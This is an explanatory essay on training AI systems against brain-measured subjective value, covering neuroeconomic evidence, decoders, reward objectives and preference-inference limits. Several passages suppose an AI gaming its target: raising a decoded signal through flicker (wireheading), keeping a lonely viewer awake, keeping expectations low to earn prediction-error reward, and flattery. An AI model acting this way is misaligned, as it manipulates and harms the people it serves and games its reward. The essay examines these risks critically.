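# Brain-measured subjective value as a target for AI optimization

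## What would be measured and what an AI would do with it

Brain-measured subjective value is an estimate, from recorded brain activity, of how much something is worth to a particular person at a particular time. It comes from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, which has mainly used it to explain behaviour. Some researchers now want to use it as a target, the quantity that developers train or run an AI system to increase.

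Chatbot developers already optimize a stand-in for human judgment. They collect people's ratings of a system's answers, train a reward model to predict how those people would rate new answers, and adjust the system until its answers score well. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things, and proposes adding a signal from the brain's valuation regions to the score. The idea is appealing because people click on things they regret and praise things they never use. But a brain signal is also a measurement, and whether an AI could safely optimize it depends first on what the instruments detect.

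### Putting a number on value

Nobody observes subjective value directly. Researchers infer it from what people choose, bid or say.

With choices, the inference runs through a model. Suppose a person decides many times between a sure $5 and various gambles. The researcher assumes a formula for how she turns amounts and odds into worth, and a rule by which a wider gap in worth makes her choice more predictable. A common rule for options A and B is

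P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where V is an option's value and β is how sharply she responds to differences. With β = 1, a gap of one point means she takes the better option 73 percent of the time, and a gap of three points means 95 percent. The researcher then searches for the parameters that make her actual choices most likely. The resulting values depend on the formula, as Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, point out. They also find the term "subjective value" attached to the worth of a single outcome (winning $12), to the worth of a gamble that might pay $12, and to the gap between that gamble and the alternative. A brain signal could follow any of these.

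Bids give a more direct figure if people have a reason to bid honestly. The usual tool is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025), an experiment on how people value bundles of goods, each participant had $20 in cash and typed the most they would pay for each item. At the end, the experimenters drew one trial at random. If it was a bidding trial, they also drew a random price between $0 and $20. Participants who had bid at least that price bought the item at that price, and the others kept the money.

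A person does best by bidding exactly what an item is worth to her, because her bid determines only whether she buys it, not the price she pays. Suppose a mug is worth $8 to her. Bidding $12 instead of $8 changes the result only when the price falls between $8 and $12, and then she overpays. If she bids $5, she misses the mug at prices between $5 and $8, when buying it would have left her better off. Averaged over all possible prices, though, the overbid costs her only 40 cents and the underbid about 22.

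Ratings are cheaper to collect, but people's answers have no consequences for them. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, note that people overstate what they would pay when a purchase is imaginary, and that real purchases are associated with more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex than imaginary ones. A liking scale may also measure how pleasant something is rather than what a person would give up to get it.

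### Fitting the recording to the number

Most reported value signals come from a few brain regions. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies beside it, behind the eye sockets. Stott and Redish (2015) warn in *Representations of Value in the Brain* that some papers use the two names for the same thing. The ventral striatum is much deeper and receives dense input from the dopamine system, which researchers think drives learning from reward.

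To find a value signal, a researcher typically shows people the items in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which follows the changes in blood oxygen that trail neural activity. For each small cube of tissue she fits a line:

signal = a + b × bid + noise

Brain tissue carries a value signal where b is reliably above zero across participants. Newton-Fenner and colleagues pooled 24 such studies, all using the auction, with 731 participants. Higher bids went with more activity in the left vmPFC, the ventral striatum on both sides, and parts of the lateral frontal cortex and insula. This pooled map is good evidence of where value signals occur, but it doesn't show how precisely anyone could estimate how much one person values one item.

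To do that, researchers reverse the fit and train a decoder, a model that takes in the recording and outputs an estimate of value or preference. The decoder is still trained and checked against bids, choices or ratings, so success at "reading value" shows only that it can reproduce those responses. Researchers need a separate argument to claim that it picks up something truer.

It is also uncertain whether the signal is present when nobody is asking for a valuation. Newton-Fenner and colleagues cite several studies in which activity in valuation regions tracked an object's value while people judged something irrelevant to it. But one of the experiments they pooled, with 26 participants, found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum tracked value during purchase decisions and not during perceptual ones. People watching a video feed make few purchase decisions, so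 the signal may be absent then.

### What each instrument reaches

Donoso compares the main recording methods, which involve large trade-offs. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain.

| | fMRI | Scalp EEG | ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Whole brain, including the ventral striatum | Mainly cortex | The patch of cortex under the electrodes |
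| Spatial detail | High | Low | Very high |
| Speed | Slow (seconds) | Fast (milliseconds) | Fast (milliseconds) |
| Portability | None; the person lies still in a scanner | Wearable | Needs medical supervision |
| Cost | High | Low | High for surgery, low for recording |

In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making in human frontal cortex* (2023), people bid up to 200 New Taiwan dollars for snacks in the same kind of auction while implanted electrodes recorded from their frontal cortex. Few people will have brain surgery to get better recommendations, so any consumer product would probably rely on scalp EEG, which does not directly record the deep reward regions.

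EEG picks up little signal from the ventral striatum because neurons there do not line up at right angles to the skull as cortical neurons do, so their electrical fields fail to add up (Herzog, Vähäsarja and colleagues, 2026, *From surface to depth*). The little signal that remains must cross other tissue, where it weakens and mixes with the activity of nearer regions, so scalp recordings can give only an indirect estimate. Herzog and colleagues used simultaneous EEG and fMRI recordings from 19 healthy men to train a network to reconstruct the ventral striatum's fMRI signal from the EEG, after shifting the two by six seconds to allow for the slow blood response. On held-out runs, the reconstruction correlated with the real signal at about 0.32, compared with 0.21 for a simpler linear model. The link is real, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

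### Value, reward and prediction error

Even a perfect recording of the ventral striatum would leave open which quantity it measures. The value of an option is a forecast of what a person will get from it. The reward is what she then gets. The prediction error is how far things turned out better or worse than she expected, and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward, the standard formula for it is

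δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is her situation before an event and s′ is her situation after it. V is the value she expects from a situation onward, r is the reward she receives in between, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards.

Suppose a viewer opens a video app expecting the session to be worth 5. The first clip gives her a reward of 2 and leaves her in a situation worth 4, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The prediction error is then δ = 2 + 3.6 − 5 = 0.6, so the clip was better than she expected. Once she has learned to expect 5.6, the same clip and outcome give a δ of zero. If a friend's praise had led her to expect 7, δ would have been −1.4, even though the clip was just as good. An assistant rewarded for δ could therefore earn more by keeping her expectations low and then surprising her, without finding her better videos.

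These quantities can be hard to tell apart in brain recordings because they rise together in most experiments. Zhu (2025), in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, models a recording as a noisy function of some hidden quantity, with dopamine activity closer to δ and vmPFC activity closer to V. One small experiment pooled by Newton-Fenner and colleagues, with 16 participants, supports this split. It linked the medial OFC to the worth of a snack, the central OFC to its worth minus the price, and the ventral striatum to prediction error. In rats, Stalnaker, Liu and colleagues (2018) found what their title states, *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*. But in the pooled map, ventral striatum activity also rises with bids, so activity there does not by itself show which quantity is being measured. The network that Herzog and colleagues built has the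 same problem. It learned from a gambling task, using the patch of striatum they had picked because it best separated wins from losses, and that signal is closer to reward or surprise than to the worth of an option someone is still considering.

### From the person to the AI system

A device records a person's brain activity, a decoder turns the recording into a score, and an AI system acts on the score. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, built a complete system of this kind. Ten people wearing 64-electrode EEG caps each viewed 130 AI-generated images and marked every one as satisfying or not. The best decoder told the two apart about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the live version, the decoder estimates the probability that the viewer is satisfied. If it falls below 0.5, a language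 model critiques the image and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes a new image.

With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfying images rose from 65 percent at the first attempt to 92 percent after the loop. Some of that gain presumably came from the extra attempts alone, since the loop was not compared with an equal number of retries without the EEG. The decoder's 81 percent accuracy applies only to clear cases, because the researchers dropped trials on which people changed their minds at a second look. It is also unclear whether the decoder depends on valuation regions, since its accuracy fell only to 76 percent without the frontal electrodes.

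In that set-up, the person has to see each image before it gets a score. Alternatively, an encoding model, which is trained to predict the brain's response to a stimulus, can take the place of a new recording, and a decoder can then turn the predicted response into a score. Donoso allows for either method, but training a large AI system would need predicted scores, since no group of volunteers could view every output.

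The most ambitious encoding model so far is TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) describe in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. They built and tested it on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. Given a video with its sound and words, it predicts a group's average response better than most individual members' own recordings do. But subjective value belongs to one person, and the model is best at predicting the typical viewer's response. Adding up to an hour of someone's own scans improves the fit to that person. The model's accuracy is two to three times lower in deep brain regions than in the cortex.

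### A thousand videos

For example, an assistant might have 1,000 candidate videos for one viewer and play her the one with the highest decoded value. Parts of this already exist. *Brain Topography Adaptive Network for Satisfaction Modeling in Interactive Information Access System* (2022) describes using satisfaction estimated from EEG to re-rank search results and predict video ratings. *EEG-SVRec* (2024) is a dataset of EEG recorded while people browsed short videos, and recommendations improved when the algorithms used the EEG.

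Live measurement is too slow to rank the videos by itself. At the 28 seconds that Zhang and colleagues needed per image, 1,000 candidates would take nearly eight hours, and by then she would have seen them all. So the assistant predicts a score for every candidate, plays the one with the highest prediction, and perhaps uses a headset to correct its predictions afterwards. If v is what a video is worth to her and m is its decoded score, then m = v + e, where e is everything that changes the score without changing the worth.

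It is unclear how large e might be, but an early test is discouraging. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran 48 YouTube videos through TRIBE and compared its predicted brain response, second by second, with the moments viewers replayed most. The correlation was 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, and the predicted vmPFC response did no better than chance. The overall predicted response also failed to pick out the more viewed or better liked videos, though this was a weak test because all 48 were already popular. Replays are a crude stand-in for worth, and the brain surface used for the predictions excludes the ventral striatum. Still, a model that predicts brain responses well may not predict what people want.

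Decoded value is a safe target only if it tracks what matters and keeps doing so under strong optimization. A small e is not enough for it to track what matters, because v is only what the video is worth to her at that moment. Whether watching it leaves her better off depends on a welfare criterion, an explicit standard for when a person is better off. Zhu argues that no recording supplies such a standard.

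A measure that worked well enough in the laboratory can stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it strongly. This is called proxy failure, or often Goodhart's law. TRIBE v2 provides a small example. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a computer adjusted an image to raise the model's predicted activity in the brain's face area. The resulting image was not a face, but it scored 0.343, while a photograph of a real face scored 0.080.

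In wireheading, which is more direct, a system raises a reward signal by acting on the signal or its source rather than on what the signal should track. The assistant might find that a certain flicker shifts the viewer's EEG in the way the decoder counts as satisfaction, and favour videos that flicker. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, though its exact definition is disputed. For example, the assistant might find that the viewer values almost anything more when she is lonely at one in the morning, and learn to keep her up. A better decoder would not prevent this, because the decoder is correctly measuring how much more she values the next video at that hour.

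## The case for training AI on measured value

The assistant with a thousand videos ranked them only by decoded value. Donoso proposes a more cautious approach called "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which developers would still collect ratings and train a reward model on them, but would add a brain signal as a second source of reward. The proposal is theoretical and comes from a researcher at a neurotechnology company. The closest thing to a test so far is the image generator that redrew pictures when a viewer's EEG suggested she was dissatisfied.

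### The objective

Training would push up this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. E is an average over many prompts and the answers that the model itself generates.

The first term, r, is the reward model's score. The new term, B, is a single number, measured or predicted, for the activity in the ventral striatum, vmPFC or OFC as a person takes in the answer, and α sets its weight. The last term, weighted by β, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. The penalty grows as the model gives an answer more often than the reference model would. Developers include it because scores become unreliable for answers unlike those people have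 rated, although it does not always prevent problems.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A flattering answer scores 2.0 with the reward model and 0.2 on the valuation signal, while a candid one scores 1.8 and 1.0. The flattering answer scores higher with the reward model alone, but adding the valuation signal with a weight of α = 0.5 brings the totals to 2.1 for flattery and 2.3 for candour, so training shifts the model toward candour. If the model comes to give the candid answer four times as often as the reference model did, and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers that answer's total by about 0.14, and it still scores higher. At twenty times as often, the penalty is 0.30, which is more than the candid answer's 0.2 advantage.

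These numbers assume that candour moves a rater's valuation regions more than flattery does. The reverse is at least as easy to imagine.

The settings also matter, because the brain signal could easily outweigh the ratings it is meant to complement if α is large or if B varies more than r does. If training reaches the maximum of J, a one-point lead on B multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by e^(α/β), which is about 148 in this example.

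### What a recording could add to a rating

Donoso starts from the premise that everything a person writes, says or clicks originates in brain activity, most of which never shows up in behaviour. A brain recording might therefore hold information about what people value that no rating contains.

Ratings are coarse. A rater who reads two long answers and picks one conveys at most one bit, and the developer doesn't learn which paragraph decided the choice. Donoso suggests combining brain recordings with eye tracking, so that developers could match the signal to the passage the rater was reading and reward the model for the parts the rater valued. Ratings can also be insincere, since raters may hurry or approve of whatever they think their employer wants to hear.

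Some valuation is automatic, and Donoso cites evidence that the ventral striatum drives effort even for rewards people don't consciously notice. Such a response is presumably harder for a rater to fake than a rating, but she would not always stand by it. She may enjoy a cruel joke for a second before deciding it was a bad answer, and her considered rating is arguably the better guide.

A less ambitious idea is to use brain signals to decide how much to trust each rating. Experiments have linked vmPFC activity to people's confidence as well as to value, and Donoso suggests weighting ratings by such signals. If one rater gives an answer 8 out of 10 with a confidence of 0.9, and another gives it 4 with a confidence of 0.3, the weighted average is 7 instead of 6. Signs of effort or mental conflict could flag answers that were hard to judge, and signs of surprise could flag answers that need more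 raters. Developers could also train the reward model to predict the brain signal alongside the rating, which might make it more robust. None of these uses rewards the model for a high valuation signal, so they look safer than adding B to the score. But confident raters can be wrong, and developers can get much of the same information by asking raters how sure they are.

Adding EEG caps to rating sessions that already take place would, Donoso argues, cost little extra.

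### When brain data are worth their cost

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, describes two situations in which brain data would be worth collecting: when behaviour cannot reveal the information, and when brain recordings provide more information per dollar than behaviour does.

The second requirement is hard to meet. They use a benchmark of 10 bits per second, an estimate of how fast people convey information through a wide range of overt behaviour. In the results they surveyed, implanted electrodes reached about 13 bits per second in decoding speech, fMRI about 7 in decoding text, and EEG about 1.3 in spelling. Some EEG systems were much faster when people looked at flickering symbols, but that method has little to do with training AI. fMRI is also expensive to run, which leaves implants and perhaps ultrasound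 as the candidates for large-scale collection.

All of these rates come from decoding words, images and movements, and decoding value is likely to be much slower. The EEG image generator's decoder is 81 percent accurate, so it provides about 0.3 bits per image if satisfying and unsatisfying images are equally common. An honest button press provides one bit and takes almost no effort.

The case for brain data must rest mainly on information that behaviour doesn't reveal. Mineault and colleagues suggest moral judgment, complex emotions and long-term decisions, which people struggle to label well. They also suggest states that may not match a person's behaviour, such as motives, trust and sycophancy. But they found no study that clearly showed fine-tuning on brain data helps with anything directly relevant to AI safety. In one study, fine-tuning language models on fMRI data from people making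 moral decisions brought no benefit, possibly because there was too little data. They recommend recording each person for at least tens of hours, and ideally hundreds.

### Separating what people want from how they err

A more principled reason to think that behaviour leaves something out is that people make mistakes, and an observer who sees only what they do cannot tell which actions are mistakes.

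Suppose a woman sets a lock on her video app at noon so that she will go to bed on time. At midnight she gets around the lock and watches until two. Here are two explanations:

| | Sleep is what she really wants | Videos are what she really wants |
|---|---|---|
| True worth | Sleep 10, videos 6 | Sleep 10, videos 12 |
| Her error | She doubles the worth of anything available right now | She halves the worth of videos when they are hours away |
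| At noon | 10 against 6, so she sets the lock | 10 against 6, so she sets the lock |
| At midnight | 10 against 12, so she watches | 10 against 12, so she watches |

Both explanations predict everything she does, but an assistant that believed the first would help her keep the lock on, while one that believed the second would help her take it off.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is completely general. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. These produce her policy π = p(R), the full list of what she would do in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can output π no matter what the reward is. More observation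 cannot help, because the result holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R, and find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, she wants exactly what she does at every moment and never errs. In a third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time. For any sensible explanation that fits her behaviour, reversing both her goals and her planner gives another that also fits and is about as simple. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a mother loves her children or hates them and fails every time she tries to harm them.

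An AI that acts on its guess about a person's goal risks falling far short of that goal. Whatever the AI does, some goal consistent with the person's behaviour would make its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

To get any further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot supply. One such assumption, built into the choice rule in the previous section, is that people are rational apart from random noise. But real errors are often systematic. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A decoder trained on those bids would learn to reproduce the influence of the digits along with the worth of the goods.

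### Whether brain data could supply the missing assumptions

The theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Two people who behave identically might have different things going on in their heads, and a recording might show the difference. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain data could ease the problem for this reason. For example, researchers could try to work backwards from prediction errors to rewards. Rearranging the formula from the previous section gives

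r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

For the viewer in the earlier example, this gives 0.6 − 3.6 + 5 = 2, the reward she got from the clip. In practice, as Mineault and colleagues note, signals in the reward system are varied, depend on a person's internal state and change over time.

But even a perfect value decoder would not settle the case of the woman and her lock. Its readings would be 10 against 6 at noon and 10 against 12 at midnight under either explanation, because the explanations differ only in which reading counts as the error. A recording might also show her struggling for self-control at midnight, which would be useful information that she might not volunteer. Someone would still have to decide whether she was resisting an impulse that conflicted with her true goal or was held back by a needless scruple.

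Brain data also have identification problems. Mineault and colleagues describe a comparison of two language models, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English. The two models predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well, so the match with the brain didn't show which objective, if either, resembles the brain's own.

Recordings could help apply an assumption once people have made it. Suppose a developer decides that what someone values when rested should count for more than what she values when exhausted. This is a much weaker assumption than that she is always rational. A headset might help show which state she is in, but people have to decide which state counts for more. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions. Asking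 people may reveal these assumptions more directly than scanning their brains, although their answers vary with culture and even with the order of the questions.

### Looking for the source of values

Some writers on AI safety forums hope to find the brain mechanisms that produce values, instead of measuring their output moment by moment. The forum post *Neuroscience and Alignment* calls the human brain a working example of a value-aligned system. It argues that building AI systems that accept correction requires a lot of difficult philosophy, and that controlling them requires predicting systems that are inherently hard to predict. Decoding human values "directly from the source", it argues, would be ordinary science.

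The post also addresses the objection that values can't be separated from the rest of the brain. If they can't, a system needs everything in the brain to have human morality, so training on ratings must also fail, because a language model does not simulate a whole brain. Neuroscience, which is useful if values are separable, would then be even more necessary.

The second half of this argument is weak. A system might behave well without reproducing all the processes that make people do so, just as a calculator adds correctly without working like a child doing sums. One commenter identified a difficulty with the first half. Values might be represented so cleanly that anyone studying the brain closely would find them, or they might be separable only after someone has decided what to count as a value, which is the identification problem again. Another commenter compared moral reasoning to a puddle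 that fits its hole, since it works in a brain of a certain size, under certain social pressures, and might take a different shape in a far more powerful mind. The post's author replied that most people would still keep the drive not to kill their friends and family, and that finding out what determines a person's values is a technical problem, even if a hard one.

Mineault and colleagues consider a version of this project in which researchers infer the brain's reward functions and build some of them into AI. They expect to find many rewards rather than one, including food, sleep, affection and social recognition. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls such a reward function an "N-entry scorecard". Many of the entries lose their appeal once a person has had enough, and they change over a lifetime. Mineault and colleagues propose leaving out drives such as aggression and power-seeking.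 That seems sensible, but the brain contains those drives too, so the reason for leaving them out has to come from something other than brain measurements.

### Getting people to tell the truth

The best experimental support for using brain data comes from economics experiments on people who know what they want but have a reason to lie about it. Everyone in an apartment building benefits from a security guard, whether or not they help to pay. If each resident's share of the bill depends on how much she says the guard is worth to her, she does better by understating it. If enough residents do this, the building goes without a guard that everyone wanted. Economists call this free-riding. They have proved that no payment rule based only on what people report can always lead to the right purchasing decision while also making honesty everyone's best strategy, covering the exact cost and leaving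 nobody expecting to lose by taking part.

In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) got around this result by adding a brain measurement to the reports. Ten people each made 50 decisions in an fMRI scanner. For each decision, a screen showed how much an abstract good would be worth to them if their group bought it. The amount was equally likely to be low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10). They then reported "low" or "high" and were free to lie. After all the scans, the researchers matched up groups of 5 to 25 members. The good cost $5 per member, and the group bought it if the reported values added up to more than the total cost.

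A decoder guessed from each person's brain activity whether the value on the screen had been low or high. For each decision, the researchers trained it on that person's other 49 decisions, using the 100 points in the brain that had best distinguished high from low. If the group bought the good, each member's tax depended on both the report and the guess. The amounts follow from the calculations in Krajbich's doctoral thesis (2011):

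| | Decoder guesses high | Decoder guesses low |
|---|---|---|
| Person reports high | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Person reports low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

An equal adjustment to everyone's tax then made the total match the cost.

The participants had heard that the decoder was right 60 percent of the time, as it had been in an earlier calibration run with 14 people. At that rate, someone with a high value pays an average of 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7 if she tells the truth and 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10 if she lies. Someone with a low value pays an average of nothing if she tells the truth and $10 if she lies. The decoder's guess contradicts 40 percent of honest reports and 60 percent of lies, and the gaps between the taxes are large enough that this modest difference gives participants a good reason to be honest. A decoder with 60 percent accuracy provides only about 0.03 bits per decision,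 but that was enough because the participants already knew their values and the signal only had to make lying expensive.

People with high values reported them truthfully 99.5 percent of the time, and people with low values 96.5 percent of the time. The groups achieved 93 percent of the benefit they could have had if everyone's value had been public knowledge. The researchers calculated that the best possible rule without brain data would have achieved 23 percent.

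The result depended on people's beliefs about the decoder as much as on its actual accuracy. In the main experiment the decoder was right only 56 percent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so it may have done little better than guessing. People with high values earn more by being honest only if the accuracy is above about 55 percent. But the participants got no feedback, and when asked afterwards they estimated the accuracy at 64 percent on average. The researchers had also told them that honesty would earn them the most and shown them the calculations. This rules out confusion as a reason for lying, but it makes it hard to know how much of the honesty came from the payments rather than the advice.

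The experiment also did not measure subjective value in the ordinary sense. The researchers assigned the values, and the decoder could use activity anywhere in the brain, so it may have detected the sight of a large number rather than how much someone wanted something. The value a person places on a real security guard would be harder to decode. In a follow-up, *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design*, Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel (2017) ran two more experiments in more complicated settings. They found that the method could handle many possible values and reports, as well as the aversion to risk and loss that most participants showed.

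In Caltech's announcement of the original study, senior researcher Antonio Rangel imagined scanning a random sample of people to decide whether a highway is worth building, and said of the arrangement that "no one is hurt by it". That is true only on average. At 60 percent accuracy, an honest person who values something at about $1 faces a $30 tax for it four times out of ten, before the adjustment. Such losses mostly even out over 50 laboratory decisions, but they can't even out over a single decision about a highway.

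AI developers could borrow the method to keep raters honest by paying them more when their ratings agree with a brain signal. This would meet the first of the roadmap's conditions, since raters who have a reason to lie will not reveal the truth through their ratings. It would work only if nobody could control the signal. Krajbich and colleagues argue that participants benefit from a more accurate decoder, but this is true only of those who have already decided to be honest. A participant who valued the good highly but learned to make her brain look "low" could report "low" and receive $20 whenever the group still bought the good. Participants were free to try this, but they had little chance of learning how from about half an hour of decisions in the scanner without feedback. An AI system trained on Donoso's objective would get feedback on B at every step, and a higher reward whenever it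 found a way to raise B.

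## The case that the brain has a single value scale

Donoso's objective adds a single number, B, to each answer's score, whether the answer is a joke, a recipe or bad news about a business plan. Averaging these numbers makes sense only if the brain values all such answers on the same scale, as many neuroeconomists think it does.

### Why a brain might need one

Someone choosing between an ice cream and a magazine can't compare them by sweetness or by number of pages. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) sets out the standard theory of how people make such choices. The brain works out a single number for each option, its subjective value, which acts as a common currency, and the person takes the option with the highest number.

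A single value scale, or common currency, would require the brain to store much less. A brain that stored a separate preference for every pair among 100 goods would need 4,950 preferences, and none of them would cover a 101st good. With a single scale, it would need 100 values, plus one for each new good.

A single scale would also explain why people's choices are mostly consistent. Harvard University's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, and who should therefore prefer lobster to salmon. Economists call this property transitivity. It follows if each dish has its own number and the diner always picks the dish with the larger number.

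Consistent choices don't prove that the brain computes values. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl as if it were minimizing its height, but it doesn't calculate height. Economists can do most of their work with "as if" values. A brain-based target for AI depends on the stronger claim, made by neuroeconomists, that the brain computes values explicitly, as neural activity that someone could in principle record.

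### Four tests

A recorded signal would have to pass four tests to count as the brain's value scale.

| Test | The signal passes if | If it fails, an assistant that maximizes it might |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | It follows the worth of food, money, company and other goods in the same way | Favour whichever kind of good the signal covers best |
| Amounts | Equal steps in worth produce equal steps in the signal | Give up one large benefit for two tiny ones |
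| Independence | An option's reading stays the same whatever else is on offer | Raise a video's score by showing it beside a dull one |
| Use in choice | Changing the signal changes what the person chooses | Push up activity that has no bearing on what she wants |

The test of amounts is easy to overlook because choices between single items reveal only an order. If a viewer prefers a phone call to a documentary and a documentary to a cartoon, her choices fit the values 3, 2 and 1, but also 100, 2 and 1. Two documentaries are worth more than one call under the first set of values and far less under the second. An AI system trained on average scores constantly makes trade-offs that depend on these amounts.

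### Single neurons and the price of juice

In 2006 the neurobiologists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the OFC of monkeys choosing between two juices. They varied the amounts, which allowed them to work out an exchange rate. Suppose a monkey can have one drop of grape juice or several drops of apple juice:

| Drops of apple against one drop of grape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
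|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often he takes the apple | 2% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 98% |

He is indifferent between one drop of grape and three drops of apple, so a drop of grape is worth three times as much to him. Every offer can therefore be valued in drops of apple. Two drops of grape are worth six drops of apple, so he should usually choose them over five drops of apple.

The exchange rate makes it possible to separate value from taste and volume. Suppose the monkey values three drops of apple juice and one drop of grape juice equally. A neuron that tracked volume would fire more for the apple, and one that tracked taste would respond differently to the two juices whatever the amounts. Some OFC neurons instead fire about equally whichever offer he takes. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes three groups of cells identified in such experiments.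 "Offer value" cells track the value of one particular juice on offer, "chosen value" cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey picks, and "chosen juice" cells register only which juice he picked. In the 2006 recordings, the value signals did not depend on which side each juice appeared on or how the monkey moved to choose it.

These neurons are good evidence that the scale measures amounts. The firing rate of offer value cells rises linearly with value, so going from 2 units to 4 adds as many spikes as going from 4 to 6. They are weaker evidence that the scale is general, because two juices are very similar goods, and an exchange rate between grape and apple juice doesn't establish one between dinner and a friend's company.

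A follow-up experiment varied the alternative. Its main finding, according to Harvard University, was that some OFC neurons respond to an option in the same way whatever else the monkey could have chosen. If values are independent of the alternatives in this way, choices will be transitive. But offer value cells adjust to the range of values available in a session. Suppose such a cell can add at most 20 spikes per second. If the best offer is worth 4 units, each unit adds 5 spikes per second, and if the best offer is worth 10, each unit adds only 2. Ten extra spikes per second would then mean 2 units in one session and 5 in the other. The monkeys' preferences stay the same when the range changes, so the rest of the decision circuit must correct for the adjustment. A decoder would have to make the same correction, which would require information about the range.

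It is also unclear how these neurons relate to fMRI signals. Bartra and colleagues note that, as value rises, about as many neurons seem to fire less as fire more. One point in an fMRI scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the two kinds could cancel out if they are evenly mixed. The value signals in human scans therefore may not come from cells like the ones in the juice experiments.

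### Where human scans agree

Bartra and colleagues pooled 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. The rewards included money, drinks, pictures and social feedback. They recorded where in the brain each study reported its strongest effects and looked for places that met five conditions at once. Activity had to rise with value more often than it fell. It also had to rise with value when people were deciding, when they received an outcome, when the reward was money, and when the reward was enjoyable in itself, such as juice or music.

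Two regions, one in the ventral striatum and one in the vmPFC, met all five conditions. Each has a volume of less than a teaspoon. This is probably the best-known evidence that people have a general value signal, and it is why proposals like Donoso's start with these regions.

The studies agree less than they appear to on the map. The map is based on the share of studies that reported a peak within 10 millimetres of a given point, and that share rarely exceeded half. It reached 48 percent in the vmPFC for studies of decisions. Half of the 206 studies had 17 participants or fewer, so many probably missed real effects. The map also can't be used for the test of amounts, because it records where effects occurred, not how large they were.

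*Informatic parcellation of the network involved in the computation of subjective value* (Clithero and Rangel, 2014) used 104 sets of results from 81 studies in much the same literature, but with stricter criteria. Each study had to relate brain activity to a graded measure of value, because a simple comparison of good outcomes with bad ones can reflect many other things. The analysis found five clusters. The largest included both the vmPFC and the ventral striatum. Two were in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region on the midline towards the back of the brain, and the other two were in the left OFC and the thalamus.

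Clithero and Rangel then separated the results for money, for food, and for other rewards such as faces and donations to charity. Only part of the vmPFC appeared in all three maps. The ventral striatum did not, although the food and "other" groups had just 24 sets of results each, so the analysis could have missed a real effect. Within the vmPFC, the signal for food lay further back and the signal for money further forward, which they read as a gradient from concrete to abstract rewards. If they are right, a sensor placed where it picks up the front of the vmPFC better than the back might unintentionally give money more weight than food.

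Mixing many kinds of task could in principle have produced the overlap. But Newton-Fenner and colleagues pooled auction studies that all measured value in the same way, and the results again implicate the vmPFC and ventral striatum.

These regions may respond to more than value. *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) compared value signals with the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people are not doing a task. Across 466 experiments, the two overlapped considerably in the central vmPFC and the posterior cingulate. Increased activity there during a video could therefore mean that the viewer is enjoying it or that she has stopped paying attention.

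### Shared tissue or a shared code

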